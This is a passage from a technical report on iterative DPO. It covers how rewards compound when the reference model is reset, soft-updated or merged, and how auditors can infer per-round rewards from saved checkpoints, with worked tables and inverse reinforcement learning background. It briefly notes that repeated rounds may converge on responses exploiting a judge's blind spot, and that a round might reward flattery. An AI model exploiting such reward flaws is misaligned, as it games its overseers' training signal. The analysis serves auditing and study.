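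The table applies the theorem to the first example in the report's opening section, with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1.

| Rounds | Effective β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from π_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.925 | 1.92 | 1.29 |
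| 5 | 0.2 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 1.99 | 1.55 |

For DPO, this means that resetting the reference and training on the same preference data again counts the same reward twice. If the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward r, the loss is lowest when the implicit reward equals r up to a term that depends only on the prompt, whatever the reference is. With a fixed reference, a second pass changes nothing because the policy is already at that minimum. After a reset, the implicit reward starts from zero, so training adds the full r again to what the policy has already learned.

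New responses do not prevent this if the same judge scores them, because the exact optimum depends on the judge's reward function and not on which texts the trainer sampled. If each of Fu and Xue's three rounds had reached its optimum, training would have tilted the starting model once by the reward behind the human comparisons and twice by the reward model's scores.

The effective β can shrink quickly as rounds are added. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 correspond to a single round at β = 0.01, the value at which Liu and colleagues' Mistral-based model scored best. Twenty correspond to 0.005, where it did much worse. Their runs had one round each, so this comparison only indicates the scale of the effect. It suggests that a trainer who adds rounds should consider raising β as well. Multiplying β by the number of rounds would keep the total tilt constant.

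Even if several rounds only reproduce one round with a smaller β, there is a practical reason to run them. A single round at a small β has to learn a sharp tilt from the starting model's responses, which may include very few good ones. Shu and colleagues show that intermediate rounds help because each new policy produces good responses more often. They prove that, for the same total number of samples, updating the policy between rounds is more likely to produce at least one good response than sampling only from the starting model.

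For example, suppose a correct answer starts with a 1% probability, its reward is 1 against 0 for wrong answers, β is 0.5, and the trainer draws eight samples in each of three rounds. Exact tilts after the first two rounds raise the probability of a correct answer to 7% and then to 36%. The chance that at least one of the 24 samples is correct is 98%, compared with 21% if all 24 come from the starting model. However, this arithmetic assumes that the first round produces the exact tilt, even though its eight samples have only an 8% chance of including a correct answer. If they include none, the probability of a correct answer on that prompt can rise only through what the model learns from other prompts. Shu and colleagues allow for such errors with a correction for how far the actual policy differs from the exact one, and in a case like this the correction would be large.

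### Where repeated rounds lead

As T grows, the probabilities concentrate on the responses with the highest reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they keep the relative probabilities they had under π_0, and the probability of every other response goes to zero. The average reward rises steadily because, as Shu and colleagues explain, its rate of change with respect to a along the path π_a ∝ π_0·exp(a·r) is the variance of the reward, which is never negative.

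The closed form contradicts a recent paper's conclusion about the limit. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model with reward r*, and defines a target policy π* proportional to exp(r*). It claims that each round of iterative DPO brings the policy closer to π*, reducing KL(π* ‖ π_k) by at least the distance the policy moves in that round. The derivation starts from the same repeated tilt as the theorem above, but that tilt drives the probability of all but the best responses toward zero. Because π* gives every response a positive probability, KL(π* ‖ π_k) eventually grows without bound unless all responses have equal rewards.

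The running example shows when this happens. Its rewards give π* = (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), and the divergence KL(π* ‖ π_k) develops as follows.

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π* ‖ π_k) | 0.595 | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.338 | 1.120 |

The first round brings the policy much closer to π*, the second moves it slightly further away, and later rounds move it further still. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the first round overshoots, putting 99.99% of the probability on C and leaving a divergence of 3.2.

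In the last step of the proof, Li and colleagues wrongly assume that π* has the highest expected reward of any policy, so that a certain term can't be negative. But exp(r*) maximises the expected reward plus the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best response. In the example, π* has an average reward of 1.58. The policy being trained exceeds that in the second round, so the term becomes negative and the guarantee no longer holds.

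Their corresponding result for SPIN is sound. There, π* is the distribution of the human-written answers, and the optimum of each round satisfies

π_(k+1) ∝ π_k^(1−1/β) · π*^(1/β)

The reward in each round is in effect log(π*/π_k), which vanishes as the policy approaches the human distribution, so once the two agree there is nothing left to count again. However, the proof requires β ≥ 1. If we unroll the recursion, which the paper does not do, π_0 has the exponent (1 − 1/β)^k after k rounds. At β = 0.1 this is −9 after one round and 81 after two, so if each round were solved exactly, the policy would swing further past the target each time.

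The distinction affects the paper's broader conclusion that self-play methods have a ceiling set by what they imitate. SPIN's ceiling is the human data, while the exact limit of iterative DPO with a fixed judge is the response the judge scores highest among those the starting model could produce. If the judge has a blind spot, that response may exploit it.

### Distances do not add

Trainers often track the KL divergence between the policy and its current reference. When the reference moves, the sum of the rounds' divergences doesn't generally equal the policy's divergence from the starting model. In the two-round example, KL(π_1 ‖ π_0) is about 0.06 and KL(π_2 ‖ π_1) is about 0.36, which add up to 0.41, but KL(π_2 ‖ π_0) is only 0.22.

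Expanding the logarithms gives the exact relation for two rounds:

KL(π_2 ‖ π_0) = KL(π_1 ‖ π_0) + KL(π_2 ‖ π_1) + ( E_(π_2)[r_1] − E_(π_1)[r_1] ) / β_1

The last term is how much the second round changes the average of the first round's reward, divided by β_1. In the example it is negative (−0.19) because round 2 cut B's probability from 0.46 to 0.19, undoing much of round 1's effect. The term is positive when the second round continues in the same direction as the first. For example, using the rewards 0, 1 and 2 in both rounds at β = 1 produces per-round divergences of 0.32 and 0.18, but the total divergence is 0.92, nearly twice their sum.

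The gap is wider after many small steps in the same direction. For a small tilt, the KL divergence is roughly the variance of the reward divided by 2β². Repeating the tilt T times divides the effective β by T, which multiplies the total divergence by about T², while the sum of the per-round divergences grows only in proportion to T. After ten small rounds, the policy's divergence from the starting model can be ten times the sum of the logged divergences. For rewards between −R and R, a lemma in Li and colleagues' appendix bounds the divergence of one tilt by R²/(2β²), which implies a bound of T²R²/(2β²) for T rounds with the same reward.

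*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* argues that resetting the reference prevents KL from accumulating across stages. This is true of the divergence that the trainer measures, but not of the distance from the starting model, which a reset leaves unchanged and the next stage can increase. In the paper's own formula, the stages' rewards accumulate in the policy.

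The same algebra shows that if every round were solved exactly for a single reward, moving the reference and lowering β would produce policies on the same path, and any two of these policies at the same KL from π_0 would be identical. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that TR-DPO and ordinary DPO differed in quality at the same KL, so their runs must have departed from the exact case.

### Moving the reference part of the way

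The exact algebra of a soft update is simple if the update averages log-probabilities instead of weights. The derivation that follows does not come from a published paper. Let the first reference be π_0, let each round reach its optimum, and after round t set

log ref_(t+1) = α · log π_t + (1 − α) · log ref_t + a prompt-only term

Suppose ref_t is π_0 tilted by c_t·r/β. Solving the round gives a policy with tilt (c_t + 1)·r/β, and the new reference has

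c_(t+1) = α(c_t + 1) + (1 − α)c_t = c_t + α

Starting from c_1 = 0, the reference in round T has c_T = (T − 1)α. The policy after T rounds therefore has the tilt

(1 + (T − 1)α) · r/β

A soft update slows the accumulation of reward across rounds but does not stop it. If every round uses the same reward, the final policy counts it once when α = 0, as with a fixed reference, and T times when α = 1, as with a hard update. With α = 0.6, five rounds count it 3.4 times. If the rewards differ, the last one counts in full and each earlier one is weighted by α, no matter how long ago its round took place.

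The result applies when the trainer solves each round before updating the reference model. TR-DPO's soft update changes the reference model after every optimisation step, and a single step doesn't solve a round, so T in the formula can't be the number of steps.

A merged reference behaves similarly. If the reference in each round is an equal average of the log-probabilities of all models so far, including the starting model, the policy has counted the reward once after the first round, 1.5 times after the second and 1.83 times after the third. These are the partial sums of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grow very slowly. Fu and Xue fitted their averaging weights to data, so these figures do not apply directly to their runs. But averaging in earlier models, which have smaller tilts, generally makes the effective β larger. Fu and Xue kept the nominal β at 0.1 when they compared merged and latest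 references, so part of the merged reference's advantage could come from the stronger effective penalty.

#### Averaging weights and averaging log-probabilities

Real soft updates average the networks' weights. This is equivalent to averaging log-probabilities for a softmax-linear model, one in which

log π_θ(y|x) = θ·φ(x,y) − log(normaliser)

for some fixed features φ(x,y) of the prompt and response. The term θ·φ is linear in the weights, so averaging the weights averages that term, and the normaliser depends only on the prompt.

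A neural network isn't linear in its weights. Let δ be the difference between the policy's weights and the reference's, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of log π(y|x) with respect to the weights. A Taylor expansion to second order shows that the log-probability at the averaged weights differs from the average of the log-probabilities by

−½ · α(1 − α) · δᵀHδ

The error is zero at α = 0 and α = 1, and it shrinks with the square of the distance between the two sets of weights. The approximation should be good when the reference is a few small steps behind the policy. It is less reliable when a trainer merges models from whole rounds, whose weights may be far apart.

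A second complication is that language models normalise probabilities at every token. Even when each next-token choice is softmax-linear, the normalisers depend on the text so far and do not cancel between responses. Suppose two models both start with token X half the time and Y half the time. After X, both always stop. After Y, the first model continues with P 90% of the time and Q 10%, while the second does the reverse. If we average the two models' log-probabilities for each complete response, with equal weights, and then renormalise, X gets a probability of 0.625. If we average and renormalise at each token instead, X stays at 0.5. The token-level average gives more probability to responses that pass through points where the models disagree.

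Nash-MD, a published algorithm, makes the same approximation. Its theory calls for an average of log-probabilities, but Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that in practice it linearly interpolates the two policies' logits, the raw output scores for each token. They call this a heuristic. It avoids the first error, since it works on outputs instead of weights, but not the second.

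### Keeping the starting model as a second anchor

A trainer can also let the reference move while continuing to penalise departures from the starting model. Lang and colleagues do this in an algorithm for conversations of several turns. Write μ for the starting model, Q_t(x,y) for the estimated value of response y in round t, η for the step size and a for the strength of the pull towards μ. Each round maximises

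η · E[Q_t] − aη · KL(π ‖ μ) − (1 − aη) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

and the solution is

π_(t+1) ∝ μ^(aη) · π_t^(1−aη) · exp(η·Q_t)

This is an ordinary tilt of a mixed reference in which the starting model has weight aη. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the 2024 preference-training method INPO builds the same kind of mixture into a loss on response pairs.

Unrolling the update shows how it changes the sum. Let ℓ_t be the log-ratio log(π_t/μ), ignoring prompt-only terms. Then ℓ_(t+1) = (1 − aη)·ℓ_t + η·Q_t. If training starts from μ, so that ℓ_0 = 0, T rounds give

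ℓ_T = η · [ Q_(T−1) + (1 − aη)·Q_(T−2) + … + (1 − aη)^(T−1)·Q_0 ]

Each round shrinks everything that came before by the factor 1 − aη, so older rounds fade. With aη = 0.1, a round's contribution halves in about seven rounds. If Q is the same in every round, the series sums to

ℓ_T = (Q/a) · (1 − (1 − aη)^T)

which approaches Q/a, provided that aη is positive and at most 1. The limit is the policy that a single round from μ with β = a would produce. It depends on neither the number of rounds nor the step size. Lang and colleagues prove a consistent result for the version of their algorithm with a fixed learned reward, which converges to the usual RLHF optimum relative to μ.

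The table compares how many times one constant reward is counted under each kind of reference when every round reaches its optimum. The two-anchor update uses η = 1/β, so that its first round matches the first round under the other kinds, and gives the starting model a weight of aη = 0.25.

| Reference | 1 round | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
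| Equal average of all models so far | 1 | 1.5 | 1.83 | 2.28 | 2.93 | None |
| Soft update, α = 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 6.4 | None |
| Hard update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | None |
| Previous policy plus starting model | 1 | 1.75 | 2.31 | 3.05 | 3.77 | 4 |

The step size also determines how much each round's Q counts when Q changes between rounds. The convergence proof in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* uses a step size that shrinks over time, η_t = 2/(a(t + 2)). Substituting this into the recursion and counting rounds from zero gives round k's Q the weight 2(k + 1)/(T(T + 1)) in a weighted average, and this average is divided by a in the policy. This calculation is not in the paper. In a run of ten rounds, the last round counts ten times as much as the first.

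In the main version of the algorithm, Q does change, because it measures how likely the judge is to prefer a response to one from the current policy. As the policy improves, the same response wins less often. The policy converges to a Nash equilibrium of the penalised game, where no other policy is preferred to it once the penalty is included. The limit is again μ tilted by Q/a, with Q measured against the equilibrium policy itself.

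These results concern the idealised algorithm. When Lang and colleagues trained actual language models, they kept only the penalty for departing from μ, saying it already made training stable, and dropped the one for departing from the previous policy. They expected restoring the dropped penalty to improve performance but did not test this.

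## Does the sequence of references reveal more than the final log-ratio?

The composition formula derives the final policy from the rewards. An auditor has to work backwards, sometimes with a saved copy of the policy from every round and sometimes with only the starting and final models. If every round reached its optimum and β never changed, the auditor can recover the cumulative reward from those two models alone. If β did change, the auditor also needs the policy from each point where it changed. In both cases, the auditor needs the full saved sequence to recover what each round rewarded.

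### The total when β is constant

Write Δ_t for the per-round log-ratio, log π_t(y|x) − log π_(t−1)(y|x). When we add these over all rounds, each intermediate policy appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last policies remain:

Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_T = log π_T(y|x) − log π_0(y|x)

This is a telescoping sum. The identity holds for any policies that give the response a positive probability, including policies that stopped training early or are unrelated to one another. Checking it on real checkpoints would therefore test only the auditor's code.

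The assumption of exact rounds matters when we interpret the terms as rewards. If round t reached its optimum, the inversion formula gives

β_t · Δ_t = r_t(x,y) − β_t · log Z_t(x)

so the scaled log-ratio equals the round's specified reward up to a prompt-only term. With the same β in every round, adding these equations gives

β · ( log π_T(y|x) − log π_0(y|x) ) = r_1(x,y) + … + r_T(x,y) + a prompt-only term

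The left side contains only two models, so an auditor who adds up the ten implicit rewards from eleven checkpoints gets the same total as one who has only the first and last checkpoints.

### The total when β changes

If β changes between rounds, the scaled log-ratios still add up to the cumulative reward, but the intermediate policies no longer cancel. The term log π_t has the coefficient β_t from round t and −β_(t+1) from the next round, so

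Σ β_t·(log π_t − log π_(t−1)) = β_T·log π_T − β_1·log π_0 − Σ_(t from 1 to T−1) (β_(t+1) − β_t)·log π_t

The last sum is the only part that can't be computed from the first and last models. The policy produced by a round drops out of this sum if the next round used the same β. In a ten-round run where β changed once, after round 4, the auditor needs only π_0, π_4 and π_10.

The two-round example from the previous section, with β = 0.1 and then 0.5, shows the difference. The table inverts each round separately and compares the total with the final log-ratio.

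| Response | β_1·Δ_1 | β_2·Δ_2 | Total | Total relative to A | Final log-ratio | Final log-ratio relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.026 | −0.104 | −0.130 | 0 | −0.470 | 0 |
| B | 0.043 | −0.450 | −0.407 | −0.277 | −0.470 | 0 |
| C | −0.026 | 0.589 | 0.563 | 0.693 | 0.916 | 1.386 |

The final log-ratio is the same for A and B, but the cumulative reward is about 0.28 lower for B than for A, and about 0.69 higher for C than for A. No single β can recover these differences, since any multiple of the final log-ratio leaves A and B equal. Multiplying by the last round's β of 0.5 gives the right value for C because only the second round moved C relative to A. In general, using β_T for the whole run produces an error of Σ(β_T − β_t)·Δ_t, so a round with a given Δ_t adds more error the further its β was from β_T.

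The final log-ratio can also give the wrong ranking. If round 1 had tripled B's weight instead of doubling it, B would be 0.41 above A by the final log-ratio but 0.24 below A by the cumulative reward.

Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the auditor wants to know. The final log-ratio directly gives the weighted sum in the composition formula, and this sum explains how the final policy behaves relative to the starting model. The cumulative reward better describes what the trainers rewarded overall, but it makes sense only if a point of reward meant the same thing in each round. If one round used a reward model with scores from 0 to 10 and the next used a program that returned 0 or 1, the auditor would have to decide how to convert between the two scales before adding the rewards.

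### When the reference is not the previous policy

These formulas assume hard updates. If the reference in round t is some other model, ref_t, the implicit reward is β·(log π_t − log ref_t), and the sum doesn't telescope even when β is constant. For the idealised soft update of the previous section, which averages log-probabilities after each solved round, the sum can still be simplified. (This derivation, like the one it builds on, does not come from a published paper.) The update rule says that log ref_(t+1) − log ref_t equals α·(log π_t − log ref_t), up to a prompt-only term. Adding this over the first T − 1 rounds and then including the last one gives

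r_1 + … + r_T = β · [ log π_T − log ref_T + (log ref_T − log π_0)/α ] + a prompt-only term

The auditor therefore needs only one more model, the reference used in the last round. At α = 1 that reference is π_(T−1), which cancels, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. At α = 0 the reference never moves, so each exact round starts from π_0 and the final policy contains no information about earlier rewards. The auditor then needs every round's policy. If references are merged with weights that vary from round to round, the auditor needs every round's policy and reference.

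### Different histories with the same endpoints

Suppose an auditor has only π_0 and π_T. Choose any intermediate policies that give every response a positive probability, choose any positive values of β_t, and define the reward of round t as

r_t(x,y) = β_t · log( π_t(y|x) / π_(t−1)(y|x) )

Tilting π_(t−1) by this reward multiplies it by π_t/π_(t−1), which gives exactly π_t, with a normaliser of 1. Every sequence of positive policies is therefore the exact result of some sequence of rewards, so the first and last policies are compatible with any sequence of positive policies between them. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) and *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) make the same point about a single round.

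With a constant β, these histories divide the reward differently among the rounds but have the same total. The totals can also differ if β changes. The next table shows two histories with the same starting model, final model and β values (0.1 and 0.5).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| π_1 in the first history | 0.385 | 0.462 | 0.154 |
| π_1 in the second history | 0.302 | 0.015 | 0.683 |
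| π_2 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.500 |
| Cumulative reward in the first history, relative to A | 0 | −0.28 | 0.69 |
| Cumulative reward in the second history, relative to A | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first history is the running example. In the second, round 1 nearly eliminates B at a low β, which requires only a small difference in reward, and round 2 restores it at a high β, which requires a large one. B ends with the highest cumulative reward, although it had the lowest in the first history.

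The second history comes from choosing a cumulative reward and then solving the changing-β formula for log π_1. With a finite set of responses, this works for any cumulative reward, so if β changed, the endpoints and the values of β don't restrict it. Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If the auditor knows that the rewards of A and B never differ by more than 1 in a round, B's cumulative reward must be within 0.8 of A's, but the auditor still can't tell which of the two the trainers favoured.

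### What the intermediate policies add

With the full sequence and the values of β, an auditor can read each round's reward separately, in the units the trainer used. This can reveal reversals that don't appear in the final log-ratio. In the example, round 1 raised B by 0.69 relative to A on the log scale, and round 2 lowered it by the same amount, so B ended where it started. If B were a flattering answer, the sequence would show that one round had encouraged flattery and the next had removed it.

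Fu and Xue argue that changes in the reference can redirect the next round's optimisation and make performance oscillate, which is a reason to look for such reversals. An auditor who compares only the endpoints would see the net effect of an oscillation and could mistake an unstable run for a stable one.

Even with every round's policy, we can recover only the combined reward from a round that rewarded helpfulness and penalized length, not the two parts separately. The terms that depend only on the prompt are also still missing, so we can't tell whether one round's judge gave higher scores overall than another's.

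#### Testing whether one reward explains every round

If every round used the same reward r, then for any two responses y and y′ to a prompt,

β_t · ( Δ_t(y|x) − Δ_t(y′|x) ) = r(x,y) − r(x,y′)

The right side doesn't depend on t, so the β-scaled per-round log-ratios should be the same in every round, up to terms that depend only on the prompt. An auditor can test this by computing the log-ratios for a set of responses under each pair of successive models, multiplying them by β, centring them within each prompt and comparing the rounds. The running example fails this test because B's reward relative to A is 0.069 in the first round and −0.347 in the second.

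If the values of β are unknown, a weaker test is still possible. A single reward should make the centred log-ratios from different rounds positive multiples of one another, with the same multiplier on every prompt. The test needs more than one pair of responses, because any two gaps with the same sign are positive multiples of each other. In the example, the correlation between the two rounds is −0.76, whereas a single reward would make it 1.

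A run can pass the weaker test even though its reward changed. In SPIN, the reward changes with the policy. If each round is optimized exactly, its log-ratio is (1 − 1/β) times the previous round's, so at β = 2 the log-ratios halve every round. A constant reward would produce the same pattern if the trainer doubled β every round, so an auditor who doesn't know β can't tell the two cases apart.

Passing even the stronger test is evidence only about the responses the auditor scored. Two judges may, for example, agree on short answers but disagree on long ones. A failure is also ambiguous, because a round that stopped before its optimum can fail even if the specified reward did not change.

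Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine evidence from several imperfect agents in a related way. They assume an upper limit on how far each agent's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and keep all the rewards under which every agent stays within its limit. Adding an agent never enlarges this set, and they prove that the set strictly shrinks if the new agent spends enough time, relative to its assumed limit, on situations and actions that the others never visited.

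However, the intersection of these sets can't show that the agents had different rewards, because it is never empty. A constant reward makes all behaviour optimal, so it belongs to every set. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy under a constant reward is the reference itself, so a constant reward can't explain a policy that has moved away from its reference.

### Inferring rewards from agents that are still learning

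Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the observed agent has finished learning. Fewer papers study what an observer can infer from the learning process. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) traces the question to Stuart Russell, who asked in 1998 whether an observer could determine a reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

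#### Two consecutive policies

The setting closest to a pair of checkpoints comes from Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*. Their agent moves through a series of states, choosing an action a in each state s. It values future rewards at a discount γ per step and receives a bonus, with strength α, for keeping its choices random. The team assumes that it learns by soft policy improvement, which replaces a policy π_1 by

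π_2(a|s) ∝ exp( Q(s,a)/α )

where Q(s,a) is the total the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows π_1 afterwards. Jacq and colleagues prove that the following reward explains the change from π_1 to π_2:

r̄(s,a) = α·log π_2(a|s) + αγ·E[ KL( π_1(·|s′) ‖ π_2(·|s′) ) ]

The average is over the possible next states s′. The first term recovers Q up to a function of the current state, and the second removes the part of Q that comes from later steps. The result equals the true reward up to shaping, the ambiguity that also affects token rewards. Computing it requires both full policies, α, γ, and the probability that each action leads to each next state.

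In a small grid world that met all these assumptions, the method worked almost perfectly. The learner's first policy scored −19.7 and its second scored 0.72. An agent trained on the reward recovered from those two policies scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

The team then tested a harder case, in which the observer saw only 1,000 sampled state-action pairs per policy, had to estimate the policies from them, and assumed α = 0.7 when the true value was 0.3. The recovered reward is proportional to the assumed α, so this error alone inflates it by a factor of 2.3. Some learners also used other algorithms. The table shows the scores of each learner's best policy and of the observer's policy, averaged over ten runs.

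| Learner's algorithm | Updates observed | Learner's score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimum | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer outscored three of the four learners, although none of its policies reached 5.68. The difference for Q-learning was well within the variation between runs.

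Jacq and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots that learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, the observer scored 1.54 on Reacher, 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant, but −0.99 on Hopper. They suggest that the Hopper robot fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarded. On the other three tasks, the recovered reward led the observer to a better policy than the last one it had seen, but it may not be the true reward, since different rewards can lead to equally good policies.

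#### Learners that follow a gradient

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, drop the assumption that each policy improves on the last. They assume instead that the learner changes its parameters θ in the direction that increases expected reward fastest, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights ω. Each update is then

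θ_(t+1) − θ_t = α_t · G_t · ω

where α_t is here the learning rate and the matrix G_t describes how the expected features change with the parameters. The equation is linear in ω, so an observer who knows the other quantities can estimate the weights by least squares over all updates. In practice the observer must estimate G_t from samples of behaviour. The team's error bound has one part that shrinks as the observer sees more updates and another that only better estimates of G_t can reduce.

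Ramponi and colleagues used a grid world with five kinds of region, with weights of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. When the observer knew the policy parameters and had enough trajectories to estimate the gradient well, it could recover the weights from a single update. With only five trajectories per update, observing several updates compensated for the noise. They also compared their method with Jacq and colleagues' earlier one when both had to estimate the policies from behaviour. Their method recovered the weights for all four types of learner, while the earlier one failed on a policy-gradient learner and needed more updates for two of the others.

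Ramponi and colleagues also found a useful reward for Hopper, where the older method, by Jacq and colleagues, had failed. Ramponi and colleagues' observer had to fit only two weights, one for distance moved and one for the size of the action, while the older method fitted a neural network. Part of the improvement may therefore come from choosing good features in advance.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) later avoided that choice in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*. They represent the reward with a neural network and observe only the learner's trajectories, but assume its learning rate is known. They treat each group of 15 consecutive trajectories as the output of one policy and train a copy of that policy. They then use the changes from one copy to the next as the updates to explain.

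On a 7-by-7 grid, a policy trained on the recovered reward averaged 57.8 points, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The average fell to 46.9 when the copies had 32 hidden units instead of the learner's 16. The shape of the reward had already begun to emerge from the first 50 of 333 groups. Across ten repeated estimates, the recovered reward varied most for squares the learner rarely visited.

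All these methods assume that the reward stays fixed while the agent learns. *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020) also considers a reward that occasionally jumps, and analyses how well an observer can track it from the noisy gradients of several learners. But that reward is a function of the learner's parameters, so recovering it would not assign rewards to individual responses.

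#### What choices alone reveal

A sequence of choices can be much less informative than the policies themselves. The simplest case is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always picking the best option, and a no-regret learner's average regret per step goes to zero.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) proves that an observer who knows only that a learner has no regret can find the best action but cannot generally recover the reward. To find the best action, the observer can predict that the learner's most recent choice has reward 1 and all other options have reward 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on these predictions has total regret at most 1 higher than the learner's. The impossibility proof uses a learner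 that always picks the first option. This learner has no regret whether the first option is the only good one or all options are equally good. Its choices are the same in both cases, so any prediction of the reward must be wrong in at least one of them, and the errors accumulate at a constant rate.

Economists who study auctions also make this assumption. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) infers what bidders are willing to pay by assuming only that they are no-regret learners. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) describes earlier work that aimed to approximate a "rationalizable set", which contains every valuation consistent with low regret, rather than a single value.

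An observer who knows how the learner works can do better. Guo and colleagues show that two standard bandit algorithms reveal how much worse each option is, because when they stop trying an option depends on how far behind it is. However, some no-regret algorithms reveal almost nothing. One picks options at random for a fixed number of steps and then commits to whichever did best. Because its early choices are random, an observer learns only which option did best.

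Even with a known algorithm, how often the learner tries each option limits how precisely we can estimate that option's reward. Guo and colleagues prove that the worst-case average error for an option tried n times on average is at least 1/(16√n). Better learners try bad options less often, so their choices reveal less about those options.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer can estimate the reward gaps between options from the choices of a different kind of learner, one that never settles on a single option. A Boltzmann learner picks each option with probability proportional to exp(b × its estimated reward), where b is a fixed number. The learner's estimates converge to the true rewards. The observer takes the logarithm of the frequency with which the learner has picked each option and divides it by b. If the learner picks one option 60% of the time and another 20%, the estimated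 gap between their rewards is (log 3)/b, or about 1.10/b.

Early choices reflect poor estimates, but they matter less as the record grows. If the learner's errors shrink at a typical rate, the observer's average error falls roughly as 1/√T over T steps, as long as no option becomes too rare. The error bound contains the reciprocal of the smallest option probability, so it becomes useless as that probability approaches zero. The paper has no experiments and leaves open whether an observer can predict a Boltzmann learner's policy accurately, as measured by KL divergence.

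### What carries over to language models

An auditor with two successive language-model checkpoints has several advantages over the observers in these studies. If we treat a whole response as one action, there are no later steps, so the shaping ambiguity that Jacq and colleagues describe reduces to a term that depends only on the prompt. If we treat each token as an action, the shaping ambiguity returns, but the auditor can easily meet their requirement of knowing how actions lead to new states, because the next state is the text with the new token added.

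Their formula does not carry over unchanged. Soft policy improvement rewards randomness, which is equivalent to penalising departures from a uniform policy. With no later steps, the KL term disappears and the later policy alone determines the reward. Iterative DPO penalises departures from the previous policy, so the auditor needs both policies. In round 2 of the running example, using π_2 alone would put C 0.24 above A, when the true difference is 0.69, because π_2 also reflects the preferences of π_0 and the effects of round 1.

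Ramponi and colleagues' method is harder to apply to DPO, even though released checkpoints contain the weights it needs. It treats each change in the weights as a single gradient step for a reward with known features. But a round of DPO usually takes hundreds or thousands of steps on a different loss, and researchers would have to choose features that cover everything a judge might care about in a text.

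The most important difference is that the auditor can compute probabilities instead of estimating them from choices. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, analyse the corresponding case for bandits. Their learner picks option a with probability

q_a = v( (μ_a − κ)/σ_a )

where μ_a is its current estimate of the option's reward, σ_a is its uncertainty, v is a known increasing function, and κ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. An observer who knows the probabilities and uncertainties can invert v and recover every gap between the learner's estimates exactly. The unknown κ cancels when the observer compares two options, just as the prompt-only term cancels between two responses.

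Petriconi and colleagues show that this inversion becomes unstable once the learner concentrates on one option, because a small error in a probability near zero produces a large error in the estimated reward. They therefore apply it only to rounds where both options still have a reasonable probability. The tilt is just as sensitive, since an error of ε in a probability p changes its logarithm by about ε/p. The problem is smaller with language models, because the auditor can read log-probabilities directly instead of estimating tiny probabilities by counting.

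In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, response A has a probability of about 0.00011 after five rounds at β = 1, so an observer who could only sample would need about 9,000 responses on average to see it once. An observer with full log-probabilities could still recover the exact reward gaps of 1 between neighbouring responses by subtracting the round-4 log-probabilities from the round-5 ones.

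The auditor can also choose which responses to score, including ones that neither model would write in practice. Observers of a bandit or a robot see only what the learner tried. The coverage limit still applies to responses unlike any in the training data.

Someone who can only sample from the models is in nearly the same position as the bandit observers. After more exact rounds with the same reward, the policy's samples look more like the choices of a no-regret learner. They show which responses the policy prefers but little about how it ranks the others. Averaging over rounds, as one would for a Boltzmann learner, doesn't solve this, because the policy never settles at a fixed degree of randomness. Samples from early rounds, when the probabilities are still spread out, are therefore more useful for estimating the reward than the same number from the end of the run.

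## What accumulates when the model supplies its own reward?

In the runs considered so far, each round's reward came from a source outside the policy, such as a dataset or a fixed judge. In a self-rewarding loop, the policy from the previous round scores the responses for the next one. Write r_t(x,y; π_(t−1)) for round t's reward, to show this dependence. The composition formula still holds for exact rounds, so with a constant β

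β · ( log π_T(y|x) − log π_0(y|x) ) = r_1(x,y; π_0) + … + r_T(x,y; π_(T−1)) + a prompt-only term

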